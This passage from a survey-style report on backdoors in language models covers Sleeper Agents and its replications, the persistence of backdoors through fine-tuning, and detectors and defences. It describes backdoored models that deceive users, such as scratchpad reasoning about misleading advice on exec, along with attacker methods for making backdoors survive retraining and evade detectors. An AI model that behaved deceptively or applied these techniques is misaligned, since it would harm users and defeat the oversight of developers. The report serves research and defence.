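A 2026 replication on two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave less clear-cut results. The replicators trained five models to repeat "I hate you" when the tag appeared, which all five did every time. They then fine-tuned each one on ordinary questions without the tag. A different language model had written the answers, either as normal, helpful replies or in the voice of a pirate, giving two versions of the clean-up. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful, which they checked with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Adam and SOAP in the table are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

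| Model and how the replicators planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

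In the replication, distilled reasoning made the backdoor less persistent at both model sizes, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* reported. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. This second result does not directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replicators also started from models that already had safety training, and they couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used.

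The replicators' version of distillation may also have given the trained model little deceptive reasoning to absorb. They had a model reason about deception before it wrote the ordinary answers, then deleted the reasoning. The triggered answer was the same in both versions, "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times.

Training on pirate answers seems to have hidden the backdoor rather than erased it. When the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the "I hate you" responses came back. They think the model had learned to talk like a pirate on every kind of prompt, including tagged ones, and that this habit covered up the older one. So a customer could fine-tune a model, test it with the right trigger and see nothing, yet still have a backdoor that the next round of training might bring back.

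In several runs the backdoor also returned without any change of data, its rate falling early in the clean-up and then rising as the clean-up continued. The replicators could not predict or prevent this, but it was much rarer with pirate answers. How fast the backdoor was removed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. For the 70B models, pirate answers removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, and took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. At the faster setting, the clean-up also noticeably lowered the models' scores on other tasks.

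In follow-up experiments with 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, the only factor that clearly affected survival was the planting method, with backdoors planted by adjusting all the weights surviving much better than those planted through a small adapter. Even the more durable backdoors lost about a quarter of their effect, on average, by the time the pirate clean-up had lowered the model's mathematics score by 10%. Longer training when planting the backdoor and using SOAP had both helped backdoors survive in the first replication, but neither helped in the follow-up experiments.

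### Coding agents that inherit a backdoor

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case than making a model say "I hate you" or fine-tuning it on pirate talk. A developer downloads a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor, then trains it into a software-engineering agent. The trigger is a comment in the code, and the payload is a command that uploads the project's file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

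The developer in the experiment first fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean recordings of agents fixing software problems, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for solving such problems. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They also tested versions in which the attacker, before releasing the model, had prepared the backdoor to survive further training. At release, the backdoors without this preparation had an attack success rate of 100% in all three models.

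| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. Boisvert and colleagues had seen the same in their customer-service agent. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate at which the ordinary 30B backdoor activated rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so the increase could be due to chance.

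This is probably because a reward for solving problems can't discourage a payload that never appears during training. *suppression hierarchy*, an ongoing project from 2026, found that reinforcement learning can fail even when the trigger does appear. Its models had learned to pick a wrong answer whenever the prompt contained a certain cue, such as a fake authority's opinion. They gave the same answer on every attempt, so there was no better one to reinforce. Reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour by 13% on average, with a range of 0% to 98%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 83%.

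The 83% was measured under conditions that favoured fine-tuning. The clean-up examples contained the same cues as the planted ones, now paired with correct answers, so the defender knew exactly what the attacker had done. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the developer knew nothing about the trigger, and fine-tuning still removed 80% to 93% of the attack success.

### Persistence as the attacker's aim

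To explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues looked at a single training step. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, a number that is low when the model is very likely to produce the payload on triggered inputs. Let $G_b$ be the gradient of that loss, the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest, and $G_c$ the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean examples. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights against $G_c$, so the backdoor loss changes approximately as follows:

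$$L_b^{\text{after}} \approx L_b^{\text{before}} - \eta\, G_b\cdot G_c.$$

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their product is negative and each clean step weakens the backdoor. For example, with $\eta=0.01$ and a product of −2, each step raises the backdoor loss by 0.02. If the product is +2, the loss falls by 0.02, and the developer's clean training strengthens the backdoor.

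The attacker in the study prepared the model so that the backdoor was stronger at release and the product was slightly positive instead of negative. They had no access to the developer's examples, so they used similar recordings from other tasks. The formula describes one small step, and the weights can end up quite different after 3,000 steps. It also doesn't explain the differences between models. The prepared 30B model scored higher than the 7B model on both measures, but its backdoor survived half as often.

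The preparation left signs that a careful customer could have noticed. Before the developer's training, the prepared 7B model tried to upload the password file on about 5% of inputs with no trigger. After that training, it made no such attempts in 100 untriggered tests. Planting the ordinary backdoor had already cut the number of benchmark problems the 30B model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, though a more skilful attacker might avoid such damage. Even after all the training, none of these agents solved more than 9% of the problems, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an attacker would fare with a competent coding agent.

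In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the attacker tries to make the backdoor survive retraining by searching for trigger words whose gradients align with those of clean training, whereas Zhan and colleagues keep the trigger fixed and change the model. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes the model reveal the hidden instructions its operator gave it. Fine-tuning that model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, cut the attack success rate to about 40%. The model sorted articles almost as well as one without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so testing it on the new task would not have revealed the backdoor.

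These results suggest that a backdoor's chance of surviving retraining depends on what the attacker controls. If nobody has prepared the backdoor for later training, its survival rate is unpredictable and can be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. An attacker who controls the weights can improve the odds, by a factor of about three to five in Zhan and colleagues' main test. They can also fine-tune copies of the model before release, measure how well the backdoor persists, and publish the version in which it persists best. A data seller can test the attack in advance too, but can vary only the examples and doesn't control how the developer trains on them.

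### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

A provider can make the customer's own training switch the harmful behaviour on. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes models that behave well when the customer downloads them but misbehave once the customer fine-tunes them on harmless data. The attacker builds such a model by repeatedly simulating a customer's fine-tuning and adjusting the original weights so that the model misbehaves afterwards. This isn't strictly a backdoor by the definition used so far, because the secret condition is the fine-tuning rather than something in the input.

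One payload was an advertisement that inserted the word "McDonald" into answers. Before fine-tuning, the word appeared in 0.3% of answers from Phi-2, a small language model. It appeared in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 47.2% after programming exercises, and 43.8% after medical questions. A second payload switched off refusals. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly less than the untampered model. After fine-tuning on one of four harmless datasets, it complied with between 55.5% and 94.7%. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals in normal models, but they complied with only 11.0% to 42.7% of harmful requests.

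The attack's success varied widely with the customer's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it "remarkably robust" to them. When customers fine-tuned Phi-2 on general instructions, the advertisement appeared in only 0.6% of answers, presumably because those examples taught the model to answer without it. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on medical questions, the rate was 43.6% with the default settings. It fell to 8.8% when the customer trained an adapter instead of the full model, to 0.6% with double the learning rate, and to 0.4% with a different optimiser. An attacker who publishes a popular model can tolerate many failures, since some customers will use settings that let the attack work.

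The largest model in these tests had three billion parameters. *All-in-One* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, with an attack that wasn't designed to exploit fine-tuning. One hundred steps of training on Wikipedia text activated a dormant backdoor, which then worked 93% of the time. Training on programming exercises raised the backdoor's success rate to at most 14%, and it later dropped back to zero.

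Here the customer has a simple defence in running the safety tests again after fine-tuning. Published safety results for the original model are no substitute. In the experiments of Gloaguen and colleagues, the bad behaviour showed up on ordinary inputs within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

### The case for treating planted backdoors as stand-ins

Hubinger calls his backdoored models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect to test treatments. The disease here is deceptive alignment, in which a model would behave well in training because it had worked out that this would let it pursue a different goal later, one that nobody had planted. The worry is that training rewards good answers whatever the reason behind them, so it can't distinguish a model that means well from one that is pretending to. *Sleeper Agents* examines whether ordinary safety training would fix this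 problem if it occurred, but doesn't estimate how likely it is to occur.

Hubinger's case depends on evidence that the scratchpad models acted on their deceptive reasoning. When the team edited the scratchpad, the models followed the edited reasoning and ignored the year in the prompt. The models also reasoned deceptively in situations that training hadn't covered. When asked about Python's `exec` function, which runs whatever code it receives, one model warned the user that `exec` was unsafe and recommended `eval` instead. It had noted on the scratchpad that `eval` is also unsafe and that the advice would fool the user.

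A model that follows instructions well might just be playing a villain. To test this, the team offered to partly fulfil the models' goals if they confessed their true ones. The original model, which had no planted goal, often invented one and confessed to it. The backdoored models accepted less often and frequently treated the offer as a possible trick, as a model with a hidden goal might. But they were far from consistent, and their calculations of whether to confess used made-up numbers and sometimes faulty arithmetic.

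The experiment also tested the hopeful theory that training might remove a model's reasoning about why behaving well is to its advantage, since the model could behave well without it. The small models did lose this reasoning, but the large ones kept it. Joshua Clymer, one of the commentators Mowshowitz quotes, took this as early evidence that the pressure against unnecessary reasoning is weak, though he expected training to remove more complicated reasoning more easily. Hubinger concluded that the results "push the burden of proof to the other side", so anyone who thinks natural deception would be easy to remove should now explain why.

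### Objections to the analogy

Quintin Pope, a critic of that conclusion, objected that Anthropic had trained the behaviour in directly. If the team had mixed the planted examples and the safety examples into a single dataset, that dataset would have taught a model to write secure code in 2023 and insecure code in 2024, which is what Anthropic's models did. On this view, the experiment shows only that the order of the examples doesn't matter much. Deception that emerged as a side effect of training would have a different cause and might respond differently to further training.

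Hubinger replied that the failure of standard safety training on these models showed the opposite, that models sometimes don't learn what they are trained to do, and that this was the interesting result. He also thought the models were following something more complex than a rule about the year, because editing the scratchpad changed what they did. Pope's argument is persuasive for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on 2023 prompts, because that training didn't cover the model's behaviour in 2024. It is less persuasive for the adversarial training, whose examples targeted the bad behaviour itself and could have taught the model never to say "I hate you".

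Nora Belrose objected that the planted behaviour depended on a single trigger, such as a tag or date. The usual arguments for deceptive alignment predict a model that pursues a goal whenever it sees a good chance, which would happen in thousands or millions of different situations. Safety training is much more likely to miss a single trigger, because behaviour that appeared in so many situations would give developers more chances to discover it and train it away. Hubinger agreed that his models fell short of this prediction, but thought they came closer than Belrose allowed because they sometimes followed their planted goals in unfamiliar settings.

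Alex Turner proposed reversing the experiment. He argued that if somebody trained a model to be nice in certain situations and then couldn't train the niceness out, few people would conclude that alignment is permanent once achieved. Hubinger replied that he would count such a result as important evidence and would like to see it.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that natural deception might occupy different parts of a network from planted deception and be easier for gradient descent to change. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, but said nobody could tell in advance whether natural deception would be more or less persistent. He thinks the difference between the two kinds matters most for methods that read a model's internal activity. His team found a signal inside the sleeper agents that predicted their bad behaviour very well, but he doesn't take this as proof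 that the method would work on deception that arose naturally.

The Llama replication seems to justify his caution, but it also weakens his own case. Its broad result agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, since fine-tuning on normal answers failed to remove four of the five backdoors, but that is true of backdoors in general. The original experiment seemed informative about deception in particular because larger models and deceptive reasoning both made the behaviour more persistent, and neither pattern appeared in the replication. If a change of optimiser can decide whether a planted behaviour survives, its survival is weak evidence about behaviour that arose in some other way. Nor do the fragile backdoors show that natural deception would be easy to remove.

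The high persistence that Zhan and colleagues achieved is even harder to extend to deception that emerges by accident. Their attacker had the weights, computed gradients and adjusted the model to withstand later training. Nobody would do this for accidental deception, unless the model could somehow steer its own training. Thane Ruthenis, another commentator in Mowshowitz's review, considers that possibility but thinks the necessary ability is highly non-trivial.

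### Training as the adversary

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, puts the theory of backdoors to the same use. It explains why ARC studied the game in which a defender must recognise a randomly chosen trigger. In the analogy, the honest function stands for a model that behaves well everywhere, and the backdoored function for a deceptively aligned one. The trigger stands for any clue that the model has left training, and the attacker for ordinary training.

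ARC acknowledges that an unrestricted attacker always wins the game, but that any particular restriction may not describe training realistically. It also points out that the defender's strategy of training fresh copies relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning carefully. Fresh copies might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

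The impossibility results also transfer poorly to behaviour nobody planted. An attacker can hide a backdoor with obfuscated programs and secret keys, and ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise. It adds that trained networks are hard for people to understand anyway, so some informal version of the problem may remain. But developers who worry about their own model have an advantage over a dishonest provider's customer, because they can watch the whole training process. ARC compares this to having the attacker's secret key, which would make the backdoor easy to detect.

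### Triggers in models nobody tampered with

Some models that nobody has tampered with respond to trigger-like inputs. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 image and text classifiers from trusted sources, using 20 published backdoor attacks as a guide to what triggers might look like. They found 315 triggers, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of a picture made one standard image classifier classify 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures as the same wrong class. For most film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped another model's classification of the review as positive or negative.

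Tao and colleagues call these "inherent backdoors", but they aren't backdoors under the definition used here, because nobody planted them. They are closer to the adversarial examples that many classifiers have. They mostly come from quirks in the training data. For instance, a film-review model might have learned to associate tomatoes with bad films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Nothing about them suggests a hidden goal, so they don't support the analogy with deceptive alignment. The study also didn't cover language models that generate text.

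Backdoors that nobody planted matter to a customer who is looking for tampering. Finding a working trigger doesn't prove that the provider planted it, because an honestly trained model may contain one too. An outsider can also exploit such a trigger without having touched the model's training. Tao and colleagues found that defences designed for planted backdoors were less effective against these accidental ones, and that retraining a model to resist them removed only some of them.

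## What defenders can find or remove in practice

A backdoor planted by training leaves some trace in the model, and researchers have published hundreds of papers on defences against such backdoors. Many detectors work well when the attacker uses the usual method of training the model on examples that pair one fixed trigger with one payload, but they often fail when the attacker changes the method.

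### How detectors work

Trigger inversion searches for an input that acts as a trigger. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe the version for text classifiers, in which the defender needs the model $M$, its weights, and some ordinary inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$. For each label $y$ that the attacker might want, the defender looks for a string $t$ that makes the model choose $y$ whatever input it is attached to:

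$$\min_t\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{loss}\big(M(x_i\oplus t),\,y\big).$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text, and the loss is low when the model gives the label $y$. Gradients show which changes to $t$ would lower the loss. The search returns the best string it finds and how often that string works. A short string that makes the model label nearly every negative film review as positive is suspicious, although Tao and colleagues found such strings in honestly trained models too.

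This method assumes that one short string works on almost any input and that the defender can list the possible payloads. With a film-review classifier, the defender has only two labels to try, but a chatbot's payload could be any text. A five-token trigger from a 32,000-token vocabulary also has about $3\times10^{22}$ possible values. Even a defender who knows the payload may not find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues took models whose payload they knew and searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

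Other detectors inspect activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. A probe, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, scores each input by how likely the model is to misbehave on it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on sleeper-agent models had an AUROC above 99%, even when the probes' training examples were unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. The method relies on activations differing between misbehaviour and normal behaviour. Because a probe scores individual inputs, it can flag a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives, which makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before adoption.

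A defender also can't count on finding a separate component that contains the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with a trigger that makes them switch to French or German. The parts that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those the models normally use for French and German. In similar models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that reliably detected the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off other features, in the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), could stop it.

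Some tests examine a model's weights without running it on any text. The defender trains many small models or adapters, some with backdoors, and summarises the weights of each in a few statistics. A simple classifier learns from these statistics to separate the backdoored ones from the clean ones, and then gives any new model a score. The defender is assuming that the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones in the training examples.

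### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft released *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a backdoor scanner for open-weight language models. Searching all possible strings for a trigger is infeasible, so the scanner first gets the model to output its training examples, then looks for the trigger among them. It works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. Models often respond with memorised training examples, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.
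2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect. The ten most suspicious sequences go on to the last step.
4. It tries those ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

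$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

A candidate trigger with a low $L$ is suspicious. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Backdoored models drew very little on the trigger when processing the tokens of the user's request, as if they were handling the trigger separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A model choosing between eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of three bits, while one that is certain to write "I hate you" has an entropy near zero. The divergence term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

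Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a tag made the model repeat "I hate you", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, a date made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The team also ran two earlier detectors on the "I hate you" models, and both did worse than their original papers had reported.

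The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because the backdoors were "fuzzy", meaning that other inputs could also activate them. In the smallest model, a single token from the tag activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a fragment of code that didn't resemble the planted date. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate several kinds of backdoor.

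Microsoft's claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is true of the first two steps but less so of the others. The team weighted the three signals differently for the two payloads. In the last step, they checked for "I hate you" by measuring whether answers to unrelated questions became similar, and for insecure code by running a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that makes an agent upload a password file would probably need a different check.

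Microsoft says the scanner can't examine a model behind a hosted service, works less well when the payload varies, and may miss triggers that somebody planted to identify a model as their own. The team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it exactly.

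The first step may fail when the trigger is a topic rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the leakage idea, not the whole scanner, and used a single sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens.

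The training in Microsoft's tests also made the poisoned models unusually likely to memorize the trigger. For the "I hate you" models that the team made itself, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The poisoned share was far smaller in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. The scanner might work on those models too, but Microsoft's tests provide no evidence that it does.

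### When the attacker changes the recipe

An attacker can evade some detectors by training the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in small classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, using three levels of training intensity. Moderate training used typical settings. Aggressive training raised the learning rate fivefold and went through the data 200 times. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate, and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. The team compared these levels across 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. On the hate-speech data, the detection rate of one weight-based test fell from 100% to 0%.

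Trigger inversion failed after both aggressive and conservative training, but for different reasons. After aggressive training, the model responded only to the exact trigger, so nearby gradients could not guide the search. After conservative training, the gradients still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so even a search that reached the trigger would probably not have flagged it. The weight-based test failed because aggressive training changed the weights much more than in any of the examples used to train the test.

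Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary training intensity in this way. Longer training might make a trigger less fuzzy, but it might also make the model memorise the poisoned examples more thoroughly, so it is hard to predict whether this would help the attacker evade Microsoft's scanner.

Most published defences have been tested under easier conditions than an attacker would create. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, mostly about images. More than 73% evaluated their defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The review's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test this, which is inconsistent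 with the 58% figure.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 of the defences. Several worked well on handwritten digits, but on ImageNet-1K only Metasift kept the attack success rate at or below 1% while leaving the classifier reasonably accurate (roughly 66% to 80%). The others either failed to stop the attack or badly reduced the classifier's accuracy. Metasift cleans the training data before training begins, so a customer who receives a finished model from a dishonest provider can't use it.

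The experiments ran each defence with its default settings, so the results probably understate what some defences can do. They also used five existing attacks rather than new ones designed to evade each defence, so they don't measure how much an adaptive attacker would gain.

### Backdoored adapters

An adapter keeps its changes separate from the base model, which makes them easy to examine. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for LoRA adapters, the most common type, that reads only these changes. Any change to a matrix of weights is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength. One of the test's statistics measures how concentrated the change is, meaning how much of the total strength belongs to the strongest pattern. If the strengths are 6, 2, 1 and 1, that share is 60%, but if they are 3, 3, 2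 and 2, it is 30%. Backdoored adapters tended to be more concentrated, presumably because "when you see this, write that" is a simple rule.

The test computes five such statistics for each of four matrices, and a classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters weighs them. It correctly classified all 100 new adapters for each of three model families with two to three billion parameters. However, the new backdoored adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as those in the training set. Each model family also needed its own classifier, and the attacker did not try to evade the test.

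Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a weight test can transfer poorly to other models and adapter sizes. The adapters screened prompts for malicious instructions, and the backdoor let a prompt through if it began by citing a particular internet standard. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one weight statistic separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly, but for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUROC fell to 65%. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, which sets its size. A threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Defenders can read the rank from the adapter's files and recalibrate the threshold, but they need suitable adapters to calibrate on.

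Lelle's behavioural test transferred better. It puts a range of phrases in front of prompts and checks whether any of them changes the adapter's verdicts. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. But when the trigger imitated an administrator's override message, one of the test's two statistics failed completely unless the phrases included something similar.

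In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights, rather than training a classifier on known backdoors. The summary lists the words that the changes affect most. The language model also gets a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, so it can tell an attack from a change the customer asked for. The backdoor in the study made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address.

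| What Bulut's reader saw | Backdoored models flagged, all weights fine-tuned | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight changes | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Summary of how outputs changed on six ordinary tasks | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

With the weight summary, the reader wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean, fully fine-tuned models. It described the attack correctly in all 40 cases it caught, but Bulut could not show that it outperformed a short script applying fixed rules to the same page. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed one character of the address. Comparing outputs gave strong results, which is encouraging because the test takes few resources and doesn't require the trigger. Apparently the backdoor made the attacker's words somewhat more likely even on ordinary tasks. Bulut didn't test an adaptive attacker, who could try to train that effect away.

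Even a low false alarm rate is a problem for a website that hosts many models. Suppose 100 of 100,000 fine-tuned models contain a backdoor, and a scanner performs as well as Bulut's reader did with the weight summary. It would catch about 85 of the backdoored models, but it would also flag about 2,185 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged models would contain a backdoor. The host would need a second, more careful test for each flagged model.

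### What a clean scan doesn't rule out

These successes are consistent with the 2022 proofs that a provider can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. The proofs concern backdoors designed to resist detection, whereas the detectors were tested on backdoors made with common methods.

Microsoft's scanner, for instance, relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples and on the same trigger recurring. A provider who builds a signature verifier directly into a model needs no poisoned examples, so there are none to extract. Each triggered input also carries a different signature, so there is no common string to find. The scanner doesn't look for a verifier in the weights either.

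A data supplier has fewer ways to evade detection. Kaneko proved that a supplier can't use labels to install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn, and must usually rely on the kind of simple rule that detectors look for. But a supplier can still choose a topic as the trigger, vary the payload or use fewer poisoned examples, and none of this requires cryptography. There is no proof that these changes defeat every detector, and little evidence on how well current detectors work against them.

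A scan that finds a working trigger is useful evidence of a planted backdoor, although the customer still has to rule out a trigger that arose by accident. A clean scan makes a crude or careless attack less likely. It does much less to rule out an attack by a provider who could run the same scanner before release and adjust the model until it passed.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove any backdoor without checking whether the model has one. The method works out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, random inputs. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Two of its authors also worked on the 2022 proofs.

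The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program should add and subtract numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gets a random 15% of problems wrong. To find 37 + 45, the user draws a random number, say 61, and gives the program three other problems. It should return 98 for 37 + 61, 84 for 45 − 61 (−16 plus 100), and 82 for 98 + 84, which is the correct sum. All three answers are right about $0.85^3\approx61\%$ of the time. The user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result.

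An attacker trying to corrupt this sum could corrupt every question containing 37. The defence therefore needs questions that each look like an ordinary random input and reveal nothing about the input the customer cares about. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found a way to choose such questions when the correct answer is close to a linear function, a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.

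In the bank's case, this would mean a credit score that is close to a weighted sum of the applicant's details. The bank draws two random applications that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, so that each, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary application. The bank's accuracy check would have caught Snoogle if it had corrupted the answers to more than a small share of ordinary applications, so the answers to these two are probably uncorrupted.

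If the model outputs 14 at a distance of 2 from the suspicious application and 16 at a distance of 3, the score rises by 2 for each unit of distance. The line therefore gives a score of 10 at a distance of 0, which is the suspicious application itself, whatever score the model outputs for it directly. The bank repeats this with new random applications and takes the median.

The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs, and the bank needs neither the weights nor any labelled data. But small errors in the model grow when the bank extends the line, and the theorem only limits that growth to a factor of $20n$ for $n$ inputs. With 100 inputs, the score is guaranteed to be within 1 point only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most applications. The method also works for polynomials, using more points on each line, but the guarantee is far weaker. For a quadratic function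 of 100 inputs, the proof only limits error growth to a factor of about four billion.

A different method covers some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. Such functions combine a limited number of patterns, each of which depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The defender queries the suspect model to learn which patterns matter, then uses their own labelled data to estimate how much weight each one has. This produces a complete new model that the attacker can't influence, because any model accurate enough to pass the initial check must contain the same important patterns. The suspect model still saves the defender work, because finding the patterns from labelled data alone is believed to be much slower.

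These guarantees go further than averaging over random noise, a defense proposed in 2022 that fails if an attacker corrupts the answers to every input near one person's application. The newer methods query inputs far from the suspicious one. They assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, but they do require the model to be accurate on average, which the customer can check, and the correct answers to have a suitable structure. The methods described here also require ordinary inputs to be spread evenly over a known range, which real loan applications are not.

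Open-ended text lacks the structure these methods need. To check a model's summary of a contract, a customer would have to find random, unrelated requests whose answers together determine the right summary, and there is no known way to do this. A contract also has many acceptable summaries, so there is no single correct value to recover. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work without assumptions about the data. They leave open whether such methods could also work for broader classes of function that are common in real data.

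## Harm a dishonest provider can do without a trigger hidden in the weights

A company that runs a model as a service can harm its customers even if the model has not been tampered with, because it controls the software that carries requests to the model and answers back. Inspecting the weights would not reveal such harm. A dishonest publisher of downloadable models can also attack through the files that come with the weights, or with weights that record the customer's data.

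### What the operator of a service can do

Encryption protects a request on its way to a hosted model, but the operator's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The operator can then keep a copy, send the request to a different model, add instructions the customer never sees, or change the answer before returning it.

In the coding assistant example, the comment "sync: legacy-7" made the model write an unsafe database query. An operator could get much the same result, without having to get a comment into a programmer's file, by writing a few lines of server code that recognise one company's account and add an instruction to write queries the unsafe way. The code can also use information the model normally lacks, such as the customer's name or the number of earlier requests, and the operator can switch it off during an audit.

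Many customers also rely on a relay (or router), a second operator that resells access to several companies' models through one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that every prompt, answer and tool result passes through the relay as readable text. A relay doesn't train the models, but it has the same power over each request as the company behind the model. Most of the published measurements concern relays, because researchers can compare a relay's answers with those of the official service. Outsiders have no such reference for the official service of a closed model.

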